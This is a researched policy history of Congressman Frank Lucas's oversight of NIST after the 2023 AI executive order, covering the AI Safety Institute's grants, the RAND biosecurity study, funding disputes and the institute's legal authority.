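# Frank Lucas's response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

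## Lucas, NIST and the tasks set by the 2023 executive order

Frank Lucas, a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, chaired the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology from January 2023 to January 2025. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. In this one, Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities. Much of the technical work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that Lucas's committee oversees and writes laws for.

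NIST is a measurement laboratory that Congress founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Much of its work still goes unnoticed by the public. In *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* (2024), her testimony to the committee as NIST's director, Laurie Locascio mentioned the atomic clock that puts accurate times on stock trades and the cryptography standards that protect credit card numbers. *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Elham Tabassi's October 2023 testimony as head of NIST's AI program, called NIST a "non-regulatory agency" whose mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. NIST publishes guidance that companies adopt if they find it useful, and it does not license AI products or fine the companies that make them.

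NIST's main guidance on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023. The framework is a voluntary process for finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system from design through use. Congress had required it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which came out of the House Science Committee, and NIST developed it through workshops, requests for comment and public drafts.

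Congress authorizes an agency's work and funds it through separate laws. An authorization creates a program or lets an agency run one, often with a ceiling on spending. An appropriation provides the money, and a different committee writes it. In the 2020 act, for example, Congress authorized NIST to write the AI framework but provided no money for AI work. That money comes from spending laws such as the one for fiscal year 2024, which included $10 million for a new AI institute at NIST, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. Lucas could therefore shape NIST's instructions and summon its director, but his committee could not fund the agency. Biden could not fund it by executive order either. Section 13(b) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), makes all the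 work in it "subject to the availability of appropriations."

### Lucas's views before the order

Lucas began arguing with the White House about AI within weeks of becoming chairman. The dispute was over the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published in October 2022. Its five principles for automated systems cover safety, discrimination, data privacy, notice to the people affected, and access to a human alternative. Lucas and James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the office's director, Arati Prabhakar, in a letter that ExecutiveGov dated January 19, 2023, a week before NIST released its finished framework. They asked her 17 questions and wanted answers by the end of the month, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *House GOP committee leaders press White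 House on potential policy conflicts*.

They charged that the Blueprint conflicted with NIST's framework on basic matters, including the definition of AI and the principles that make a system trustworthy. The committee's announcement, carried in OK Energy Today's *Rep. Lucas charges White House with ignoring congressional AI standards*, also called the Blueprint duplicative. FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe 'conflicting definitions' in NIST AI framework* compared the two definitions. NIST's covers engineered or machine-based systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The Blueprint's is far wider, covering any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes or help someone decide. It would seem to include a spreadsheet formula that sorts applicants for a housing benefit, which few engineers would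 call AI.

Lucas and Comer also objected to how the White House had developed the Blueprint. They wrote that it had gathered comments for a year, while NIST had worked longer and more openly, releasing several public drafts.

FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin* revealed Prabhakar's reply in August 2023. The documents "are not contradictory," she wrote, because the Blueprint does not define AI and deals with the broader class of automated systems. She was right that the documents did not contradict each other, since documents with different subjects can use different definitions, but Lucas's concern was practical. His committee's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, had told FedScoop in January that competing guidance would "muddy the waters" for those trying to follow it, and Lucas answered Prabhakar in August by warning of confusion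 for industry. A company that wanted to respect both documents would still have had to work out which of its products each one covered. It is harder to establish how much damage this did. Nicole Foster, who directed AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, agreed that the documents were inconsistent but was not sure that the difference in definitions mattered much while neither was binding.

In a recorded message for the launch of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, Lucas praised the agency for a "transparent, bottom-up approach" and for practices that organizations could adopt by choice (House Science Committee, *Lucas Congratulates NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework*, 2023). He also expected the framework to help American companies compete. He kept returning to these qualities through the rest of the year.

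On June 22, 2023, Lucas opened a full committee hearing on AI by asking how Congress could support innovation that serves the national interest. He called for strategic investment, a better-trained workforce and "proper safeguards without overregulation," according to the transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Washington Times (2023) led its report with his warning against copying China's state-funded industrial policy. Lucas also argued that AI could advance without sacrificing safety, security, fairness or transparency, and said the committee was looking into research on detecting AI-generated media. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, was more willing than Lucas to discuss regulation, which she thought might be necessary, but she also wanted a balance that left room for innovation.

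Lucas made his sharpest remark about the White House in October 2023, days before Biden signed the order. In his opening statement for the hearing at which Tabassi testified, published by the House Science Committee, he complained that the White House was issuing "reports, bills of rights, and executive orders somewhat haphazardly" instead of building steadily on NIST's framework. He may well have had Executive Order 14110 in mind, since a White House spokesperson had told FedScoop in August that an order on AI was in preparation, but he was criticizing the White House's way of working and could not yet have been judging the order's contents.

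Besides criticizing the White House that day, Lucas called the European Union's approach "particularly prescriptive" and accused senators of going around their own committees to hold confidential meetings with large technology companies. He said he was not arguing against all regulation of AI development, but wanted any new requirements to be developed methodically and in the open. He did not name a requirement he would support, so it is uncertain how far he would have gone.

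### What Biden asked of NIST

Most of NIST's core work under Biden's order is in section 4.1(a), with a deadline of 270 days. Other tasks appear in later sections. The table lists them from the Federal Register text, with calendar dates counted from the signing.

| Section | Task | Responsible official or agency | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI | Commerce Secretary, through NIST | 270 days (July 26, 2024) |
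| 4.1(a)(i)(B) | Companion to the Secure Software Development Framework, for generative AI and dual-use foundation models | Commerce Secretary, through NIST | 270 days (July 26, 2024) |
| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | Initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities | Commerce Secretary, through NIST | 270 days (July 26, 2024) |
| 4.1(a)(ii) | Guidelines for red-teaming, and help in making testbeds available | Commerce Secretary, through NIST | 270 days (July 26, 2024) |
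| 4.4(b)(ii) | Effort with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar molecules | Commerce Secretary, through NIST | 180 days (April 27, 2024) |
| 4.5(a) | Report on labeling, detecting and tracing synthetic content | Commerce Secretary | 240 days (June 26, 2024) |
| 4.5(b) | Guidance on the same subject | Commerce Secretary | 180 days after the report |
| 9(b) | Guidelines for judging a privacy technique called differential privacy | Commerce Secretary, through NIST | 365 days (October 29, 2024) |
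| 10.1(d)(i) | Tools to help agencies manage risks in their own use of AI | Commerce Secretary, through NIST | 90 days after the White House budget office issues its guidance |
| 11(c)(i) | Handbook on AI in global development | State Department and US Agency for International Development, with NIST's help | 365 days (October 29, 2024) |

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output), that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people look for a system's flaws by trying to make it fail or behave harmfully. A testbed is a facility for running such tests rigorously and repeatably.

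Some of the tasks were much harder than others. Work on the generative AI companion was already under way when Biden asked for it. NIST had set up a public working group for this purpose in June 2023, and Tabassi told the committee that about 1,000 people were taking part. Lucas admired this open method. Benchmarks were harder. Tabassi testified that NIST's current efforts were only a small portion of the research needed to test trustworthy AI, and that accuracy scores alone cannot settle whether a system is fit for a given use. The order seems to allow for this, since it gave NIST 270 days to launch an initiative on benchmarks, and section 4.1(a)(i)(C) did not require NIST to finish them in that time. The order was stricter about the red-teaming guidelines, which NIST had to "establish" by the same date.

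Biden assigned a report and later guidance on synthetic content to the Commerce Secretary without mentioning NIST. Synthetic content means images, sound, video or text that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. The report was to cover watermarks and other labels, ways to detect AI-generated material and trace its origin, and means of stopping generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Section 4.5, which covers these tasks, mentions NIST's director only in part (c), where the White House budget office is to consult the Commerce Department, through the director, about labeling the government's own content. The Secretary could delegate the report and guidance to NIST, but the order made her responsible for them.

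None of these tasks placed a direct obligation on private companies, but Section 4.2(a) of the order did. In that section, Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require, within 90 days, regular reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or intended to. They had to report their training plans, how they protected model parameters from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, and other Republicans later disputed that use of it. Companies reported to the federal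 government under the Commerce Secretary's authority, and the order gave NIST no part in collecting the reports.

Parts of the order nonetheless tied NIST's guidance to compulsory rules. Section 4.2(a) required companies to report how their models did in red-team tests based on NIST's guidelines, once NIST had written them. Section 4.3(a) told the Secretary of Homeland Security to work the AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure such as power grids, and then told senior White House officials to coordinate steps toward making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. NIST would have remained a non-regulatory agency, but other agencies could have required utilities to follow a framework that Lucas had praised for being voluntary.

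The order addressed some of Lucas's earlier complaints. Section 3(b) uses the definition of AI that Congress wrote in 2020, which is close to NIST's, so the Blueprint's broad wording did not become the basis for the government's AI policy. The generative AI companion built directly on NIST's framework. But in section 10.1(b)(iv), Biden named the Blueprint together with that framework as a source of the minimum safeguards for federal agencies' own use of AI, the pairing that Lucas and Comer had objected to in January.

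Lucas appears to have issued no statement on the day of the signing. Lofgren applauded the order that day in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Reacts to Biden Administration Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She traced it to the committee's own legislation and added that Congress would have to fund the science agencies adequately for them to do the work.

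### Where the AI Safety Institute came from

The order does not mention the US AI Safety Institute, the body that would occupy Lucas most in the following months. The closest name is the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in section 4.3(a)(v), an advisory committee for the Secretary of Homeland Security that had no connection to NIST.

The administration announced the institute two days after the signing, while Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were in Britain for an international summit on AI safety. The Department of Commerce (2023) stated that it "will establish" the institute through NIST to evaluate the most advanced AI models and support the department's duties under the order. The institute's planned work included standards for authenticating AI-generated content, so at least part of the synthetic content task went to NIST. Locascio gave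 the same sequence in May 2024, saying that Biden signed the order in October and that Harris and Raimondo announced the institute in November. A timeline in a June 2024 presentation by NIST (2024) also lists them as separate events.

Several members of Congress wrongly credited the order with creating the institute. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, said on the day of the signing that the order "creates a new safety institute at the Commerce Department," in Vote Smart's *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023). She probably knew of the plan before its announcement. In December, Lucas, Lofgren and four colleagues wrote to NIST that the order had directed it to create the institute. A press release about their letter, the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023),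 repeated the mistake. Locascio's account is correct. The error is understandable because the Commerce Department itself described the institute as a response to Biden's direction and gave it work from the order. But the order didn't specify who within NIST would do the tasks it assigned. The decision to create a new institute, with its own plans for research grants, came in a separate announcement, and those grants prompted the December letter.

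## The December 2023 letter on the AI Safety Institute's research grants

On November 2, 2023, the day after the administration announced the AI Safety Institute, NIST staff told House Science Committee staff that the agency intended to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups. Vaughan, the committee's spokesperson, described the conversation in Politico's December article *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. She said there had been no apparent competition and no notice of funding opportunity, the public call that explains who may apply for a federal grant and how the agency will choose recipients. NIST did not mention the grants at its November 17 public listening session about the institute or at its December 11 briefing for congressional staff, and members of the committee grew more concerned.

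Six House members wrote to Locascio, NIST's director, on December 14. Lucas and Lofgren led the letter, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee. Mike Collins of Georgia and Haley Stevens of Michigan signed as the senior Republican and Democrat on the research subcommittee. Jay Obernolte of California and Foushee, of North Carolina, held the same positions on the investigations and oversight subcommittee. Three signers came from each party, which makes the letter hard to read as a Republican attack on Biden. The members called the order's tasks for NIST "a step forward" but criticized how NIST was carrying them out.

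The members objected that NIST was preparing to pay for research by outside organizations without telling the public or inviting others to compete. They also complained that much AI safety research was not good enough for the government to rely on, saying that findings were often self-referential, hard to reproduce or not peer reviewed, and that experts disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. They added that new ways of evaluating the trustworthiness of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could take years to develop, and that NIST should not rush. Biden had given NIST 270 days for most of its core tasks.

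The lawmakers asked NIST to put scientific merit and transparency first when choosing whom to fund, and to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other federally funded scientists. They also asked for a staff briefing on how the institute would award and use its money. Nextgov/FCW's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* listed the kinds of grants they hoped to prevent, including grants for evaluation methods that lack validity and for work that companies keep secret. Lucas had praised NIST in January for developing its AI Risk Management Framework openly, and he was now asking the agency to choose its research partners the same way.

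The complaint about the grants rests largely on Vaughan's account, but NIST did little to contradict it. A spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no determinations. If NIST had not decided, it had less to disclose on November 17 than the members supposed. But its plans had been firm enough two weeks earlier for staff to describe them to the committee, and it could have described them to the public too. NIST did at least commit to considering the competition that the members wanted.

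### The evidence for the second complaint

The members supported their criticism of AI safety research with footnotes, some of which are weaker than the criticism. They wrote that statistical analysis had debunked a paper reporting "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In that paper, from March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 a wide range of problems in subjects such as mathematics, coding, medicine and law. They concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence.

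The statistical analysis, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), dealt with a different question. It examined "emergent abilities," which seem to appear suddenly and unpredictably as developers build larger models of the same family. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning. The three Stanford researchers argued that the suddenness usually comes from how people score the models' answers.

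Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If a researcher gives credit only when the whole answer is right, the model succeeds with probability *p*⁵. If the researcher counts wrong digits instead, the model makes 5(1 − *p*) errors on average. The table shows both scores as *p* rises in equal steps.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
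|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The model looks almost useless on the all-or-nothing score until late, then improves very quickly, while it improves at a constant rate on the other score. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real errors are not independent, but their experimental results largely matched this simple calculation. They had four sizes of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted errors instead of requiring an exact answer, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. They also found, using more test questions, that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

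They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labeled emergent there appeared under just two unforgiving scoring methods. Finally, they made image-processing networks appear to improve suddenly just by choosing a harsh enough score.

None of this debunks Bubeck's paper. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test GPT-4 or cite the paper, and their argument concerns the shape of a curve across models of different sizes, whereas Bubeck's team mainly described what one model could do. A model's success on a hard problem still counts, no matter how narrowly or badly smaller models failed. Schaeffer and colleagues also cautioned that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

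Even the question of emergence remained unsettled. Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that such arguments do not convincingly debunk the phenomenon. Wei had helped to popularize the idea and so had a stake in it, but the stricter score is worth keeping for some purposes, because a payroll total with one wrong digit is still wrong. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post that appeared eight days after the letter, took the more cautious view that there "may be a sense" in which emergent abilities are a mirage.

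The members could have made a better case against the "sparks" paper. Its authors worked for a company that had invested heavily in OpenAI, and they used a version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not obtain, so nobody else could repeat the experiments exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly wrote that science suffers if developers do not release models and their outputs for independent study. This argument would have supported the members' demand for transparency much better than the claim that the paper had been debunked.

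Schaeffer's paper also complicates the charge that researchers did not revise their work in response to criticism. It directly challenged well-known results and won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main AI conferences. However, the debate was among people who study what models can do, and only partly among AI safety researchers. The members' other example came from safety research itself and caused more trouble.

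### RAND and the planned partnership

In another footnote, the members listed a report from RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government, as an example of research without academic peer review. The report, Mouton's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (October 2023), gave preliminary findings from a study of whether language models could help someone plan a biological attack. It found that the models could produce concerning text but left the practical effect to future research.

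The footnote drew attention because RAND was reportedly one of the two groups NIST planned to fund. Politico attributed this to two people familiar with the situation, an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a large technology company. Vaughan would not confirm or deny it. NIST would not say whether its staff had mentioned RAND on November 2, and RAND did not respond to Politico's questions about a partnership.

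Both of Politico's sources said people on the committee were uneasy about RAND's ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them focus on preventing catastrophes from AI or engineered diseases. RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes. Politico counted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, among the movement's members, and reported that senior RAND staff had contributed extensively to Biden's order. Critics of effective altruism told Politico that its adherents exaggerate unproven dangers, and that its links to leading AI companies could distract regulators from harms that AI already causes. The policy professional also objected on scientific grounds, claiming that people who worry about AI wiping out humanity use no benchmarks.

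These were good reasons for NIST to hold an open competition, especially if an organization that had helped with the order stood to receive money for carrying it out, but they didn't show that RAND's research was wrong. The two sources were anonymous, and one worked for a company with its own interest in how the government tests AI.

RAND published its final report, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in January, about six weeks after the letter. (This Lucas is Caleb Lucas, a RAND researcher.) RAND reported that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack, which makes it less likely that it wanted to exaggerate the danger.

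The researchers had recruited 15 teams of three people to play the attackers, as Walsh (2024) described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Each team planned one of four kinds of biological attack. All the teams could use the internet, and for each kind of attack, two teams also had a chatbot, each a different one. Experts then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility. According to the online summary *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, the main comparison covered 12 teams, and three more teams had different backgrounds. On average, the plans made with AI were statistically indistinguishable from the rest, and the experts considered none of the plans viable.

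That evidence is useful but limited. The study had so few teams that it could have missed a moderate effect, and RAND's researchers acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who was on each team. Walsh thought RAND had probably gone too far in announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since the study tested only planning and not whether anyone could carry out a plan. The result also applies only to models available in 2023.

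The members were therefore right that research like RAND's needed closer scrutiny, although the report they cited was presented as preliminary. NIST evidently found the final version useful. In 2024, it drew on RAND's finding when discussing chemical and biological risks in the generative AI companion that Biden had ordered.

It is unclear whether NIST ever gave RAND a grant for the institute. NIST had not announced any awards when Politico's article appeared. Its spokesperson Jennifer Huergo confirmed that it had received the letter and said it would respond "through the appropriate channels," according to a WIRED article that AIPressRoom reposted. On December 19, NIST publicly asked companies and outside experts for information on how to evaluate and red-team AI models. This was the sort of openness the members had requested, but NIST may have done it regardless of the letter, since it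 had to produce red-teaming guidelines by July.

### Measuring AI safety since the letter

The members' warning that good evaluations could take years has held up well. In early 2026, NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge," much the same problem that Lucas and his colleagues had raised more than two years earlier. The draft came from the AI Safety Institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

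NIST has made progress on parts of the problem. In another 2026 publication, described by ExecutiveGov, it explained how evaluators can use a family of statistical models to estimate an AI system's performance and the uncertainty around it. These models can also reveal more about a benchmark's questions. They work only if evaluators specify them correctly, and many evaluators still use simpler calculations. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation in July. NIST will supply the platform with exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. This should help with a common problem, since a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training.

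The center also works with outside organizations. In October 2026, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was Scale's first benchmark through its partnership with the center, by then called CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The 2023 letter's questions about how the government picks the organizations that help it measure AI, and whether other scientists can check their work, still apply to this partnership, even if it involves no grant.

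The problem RAND tried to study, which researchers call uplift, remains among the hardest. Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than without it, in this case to cause harm. To measure it, researchers have to recruit suitable people, give comparable groups different tools, and find a safe substitute for the dangerous act. On November 24, 2026, nearly three years after the letter, NIST released a first draft of guidance on how to run the kind of experiment RAND had attempted, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for public comments by February 22. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence," the term that an executive order now requires federal agencies to use for AI, according to NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The draft is therefore about AI in general, not only systems that surpass human abilities.

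## Money, deadlines and legal authority in 2024

Locascio testified about NIST's budget before the House Science Committee on May 22, 2024, 205 days into the 270 that Biden had given the agency for most of its core AI tasks. Much of *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2024) is about the semiconductor subsidies that NIST also manages. On AI, Lucas was pleased that the administration recognized NIST's expertise, and he expected the agency to write its generative AI guidance as openly as it had written the AI Risk Management Framework. But he described NIST's resources as "spread exceptionally thin" and feared that the new duties would distract from its core programs. He said the agency "can't afford to fumble" and worried about its short deadlines.

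Locascio told the committee that NIST was on track to meet all the deadlines, but that the work would become "very, very tough" without more funding for the AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). Meeting the deadlines would not have satisfied Lucas if the work was poor. As one safeguard, NIST was publishing its guidance in draft and revising it after public comment.

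The core programs were already in trouble. In her written testimony, Locascio described roof leaks that had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars and a radiation calibration service that had stopped because its building was inadequate. NIST had also fallen behind on the National Vulnerability Database, a catalog of software flaws that companies rely on to secure their systems. Earlier budget cuts had forced the agency to freeze hiring, let students and postdoctoral researchers go, and cut back some programs (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). Lofgren blamed Congress for those cuts and expected more. Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee were planning to cut NIST's budget by another 6%.

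### Lucas's written questions

After the hearing, Lucas sent Locascio seven written questions, two of them about the AI Safety Institute. He asked her to explain its "$50 million price tag." Locascio replied that $40.1 million was for the institute and the other $9.9 million for AI research in NIST's laboratories. The institute planned to pilot tests of the most advanced AI models before companies released them, and she wanted to turn the pilot into a reliable operation. The money would also pay for voluntary guidelines and for new ways to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons.

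She did not divide the $40.1 million among staff, computing and outside research, although outside research had been the subject of the committee's December letter. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) described plans to add 44 positions and to evaluate three benchmarks on new testing facilities in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029. Without the requested increase for AI, NIST expected to evaluate none in any of those years. NIST had a reason to make this forecast because it was asking for money, but Congress could check the forecast later.

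Lucas also asked why the institute had not published its vision document sooner. The document came out on May 21, the day before the hearing and more than six months after the administration announced the institute. Locascio answered that the institute's director had started only on February 7 and had needed about three months to build a team and consult others. Her answer explains about half of the delay, but not why the institute had gone 14 weeks without a director. By the time the institute published its goals, NIST had launched a consortium of more than 200 companies and other organizations to support it.

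NIST was slow to answer the committee's questions too. Its published replies mention an event on October 18, 2024, so NIST must have finished them after Lucas's committee voted on a bill to replace the institute.

### Where the money came from

Biden's order came with no new money, so supporters of the institute turned to the appropriations committees. In January 2024, Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell asked for $10 million to set up the institute. They expected NIST to spend the money on staff, test environments and joint research, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*.

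Stevens and Obernolte led a similar letter in the House on February 22. Lofgren and Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, signed it, as did Republicans James Baird of Indiana and Tom Kean of New Jersey, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Lucas did not sign, although Stevens, Obernolte and Lofgren had joined his December letter. His not signing is weak evidence that he opposed the money, since he defended the same amount in September.

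In March, Congress passed the spending law for fiscal year 2024, which had begun the previous October. The institute's supporters had asked for an additional $10 million. Congress instead let NIST take up to $10 million from its existing research budget, as Szakal (2024) told the agency's advisers in *NIST Budget Update*. Congress also cut that research budget by about 4%, from $890 million to $857 million. The institute therefore had to compete with NIST's other research for money from a smaller budget, which was close to what Lucas had feared.

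However, the $33 million cut was more than three times the most that NIST could move to the institute. In her answers to Foushee, Locascio attributed the damage to the cut. Congress had acted so late in the fiscal year that NIST could save only on spending it had not yet committed to, such as grants, contracts and travel. NIST planned to take $12.3 million of the cut from grants and similar awards. It canceled the last $3.8 million it had planned for a university center on forensic statistics. It also set aside up to $8.5 million a year from the same research budget for the vulnerability database.

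Congress cut some parts of NIST's research account but increased the account's funding for outside projects chosen by members of Congress, from $62.5 million to nearly $223 million. A coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025) put the cut to NIST at more than 10%. That figure is for the agency's whole budget, which fell because of a steep drop in construction money.

Lucas may share some responsibility for the cut. In late February, he supported a short stopgap and agreed with colleagues who wanted to pass full-year spending bills next, News On 6 (2024) reported. The House approved the package 339 to 85, according to the Office of Rep. Vasquez's *US House passes $468 billion spending package*. Lucas's general support for full-year bills does not show how he voted on this one, and even a vote in favor would not show that he wanted less money for NIST, since the package funded many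 other parts of the government.

For fiscal year 2025, the administration asked for much more. The amounts are easy to confuse because NIST used several starting points.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Existing research money that NIST could move to the institute in 2024 | Szakal |
| $35.0 million | NIST's AI work before the proposed increase | NIST |
| $47.7 million | Increase for AI in the March 2024 request | NIST |
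| $82.7 million | NIST's AI work with that increase | NIST |
| $50.0 million | Money for the order and the institute, as presented to the committee | Locascio |
| $41.7 million | Increase included in the $50.0 million, according to the written answers | Locascio |

The $6 million difference between the two increases probably comes from their different starting points. NIST based its March request on the stopgap budget then in force. Once Congress let the agency move existing money to the institute, less of the $50 million would have been new. The two amounts would match if NIST had moved about $6 million by the time Locascio answered. NIST did not explain the difference, so this is an inference, and the agency was still using the $47.7 million figure in June.

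The request partly supports Lucas's concern about NIST's focus. AI accounted for about three-quarters of the proposed growth in the agency's laboratory programs, and quantum technology for the rest. But the administration requested far more for NIST's buildings ($311.5 million) than for AI, so it was also addressing the agency's older needs.

Congress did not provide the increase. It kept NIST's research budget at $857 million for fiscal year 2025, and the agency planned to spend $18 million of that on AI and quantum technology combined, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion*. NIST could still spend up to $10 million on the institute.

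### Did NIST have the legal authority?

In his opening statement and written questions, Lucas challenged the deadlines and the cost but not NIST's legal authority to do the work. The question of legal authority still matters because Congress had passed no law creating the AI Safety Institute.

Through an executive order, a president can direct an agency to use its existing powers and set a deadline for the results, but cannot give it powers that Congress has withheld. Most of the tasks Biden gave NIST relied on its existing powers. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 added a section on AI, section 22A, to NIST's basic law. That section covers research on measurement, best practices and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also contains provisions on NIST's work in AI, cybersecurity, privacy and biology.

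| Work | Closest basis in existing law | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework | The 2020 act, which required the framework | Strong |
| Benchmarks, red-teaming guidelines and testbeds | Section 22A and the 2022 act's AI provisions | Strong |
| Secure software companion and guidelines on differential privacy | The 2022 act's cybersecurity and privacy provisions | Strong |
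| Report and guidance on synthetic content | General provisions on trustworthy AI | Fairly strong |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | The 2022 act's provisions on biological measurement | Weaker |
| AI Safety Institute | No law creating it; permission to spend up to $10 million from March 2024 | Open to argument |

Of the order's tasks in the table, DNA screening has the least certain legal basis. In September 2024, Lucas's committee approved a bill to amend the 2022 act to give NIST specific authority for this work. The bill does not prove that NIST lacked authority before, because Congress often gives agencies explicit instructions for work they could already do. NIST was also only helping companies and researchers develop voluntary practices.

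Those who think the institute was lawful can argue that it mainly reorganized work that Congress had already authorized. NIST can group its staff and give the group a name and a director without a new law. In its 2025 budget, the Office of Management and Budget presented the institute as a way to put NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into practice. The appropriators also agreed that NIST could spend money on the institute.

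A critic could reply that the institute was more than a renamed office, because the administration wanted it to test unreleased models, work with foreign governments and pay for outside research. Congress had not debated whether one body should do all this. For its first four months, the institute did not have the appropriators' permission to spend money. They then gave permission in a statement explaining an annual spending law, which is a poor substitute for a law that sets an institute's purpose and limits. If an administration can start such a body by announcement, the committee that oversees NIST has little say in the body's design until work is under way.

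The argument that NIST had the authority is stronger, at least for voluntary testing and guidance. The critic's argument gives Congress a reason to legislate more than it shows that anyone acted illegally. But because Congress had not established the AI Safety Institute by law, a later administration could rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress.

### The September 2024 bills

Lucas's committee tried to settle the institute's status on September 11, 2024, when it approved nine AI bills by voice vote. Lucas said they would help American businesses and workers without imposing "regulations and burdensome requirements," according to the transcript in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024). He sponsored one bill with Lofgren to train people with varied backgrounds for work on trustworthy AI. He sponsored another with Foushee to help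 more colleges take part in AI research. The committee also approved bills on AI education and on giving researchers access to computing power and data.

At least four of the nine bills gave work to NIST. They included the DNA screening bill and bills to have the agency help small businesses use AI and study how developers build and describe their systems. Baird, who sponsored the bill on developers' practices, pointed out that it contained no new funding for NIST. Less than four months earlier, Lucas had warned that extra duties could distract the agency from its core programs. His committee was now adding such duties, although both parties had negotiated the legislation.

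The AI Advancement and Reliability Act, from Obernolte and Lieu, mattered most for the AI Safety Institute. It would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST to evaluate AI systems and develop voluntary standards and best practices. Lucas called the institute the center's "predecessor," so he was backing a replacement with a similar mission and a legal basis. Lofgren supported the bill but thought the name change was unnecessary and could cause confusion at home and abroad.

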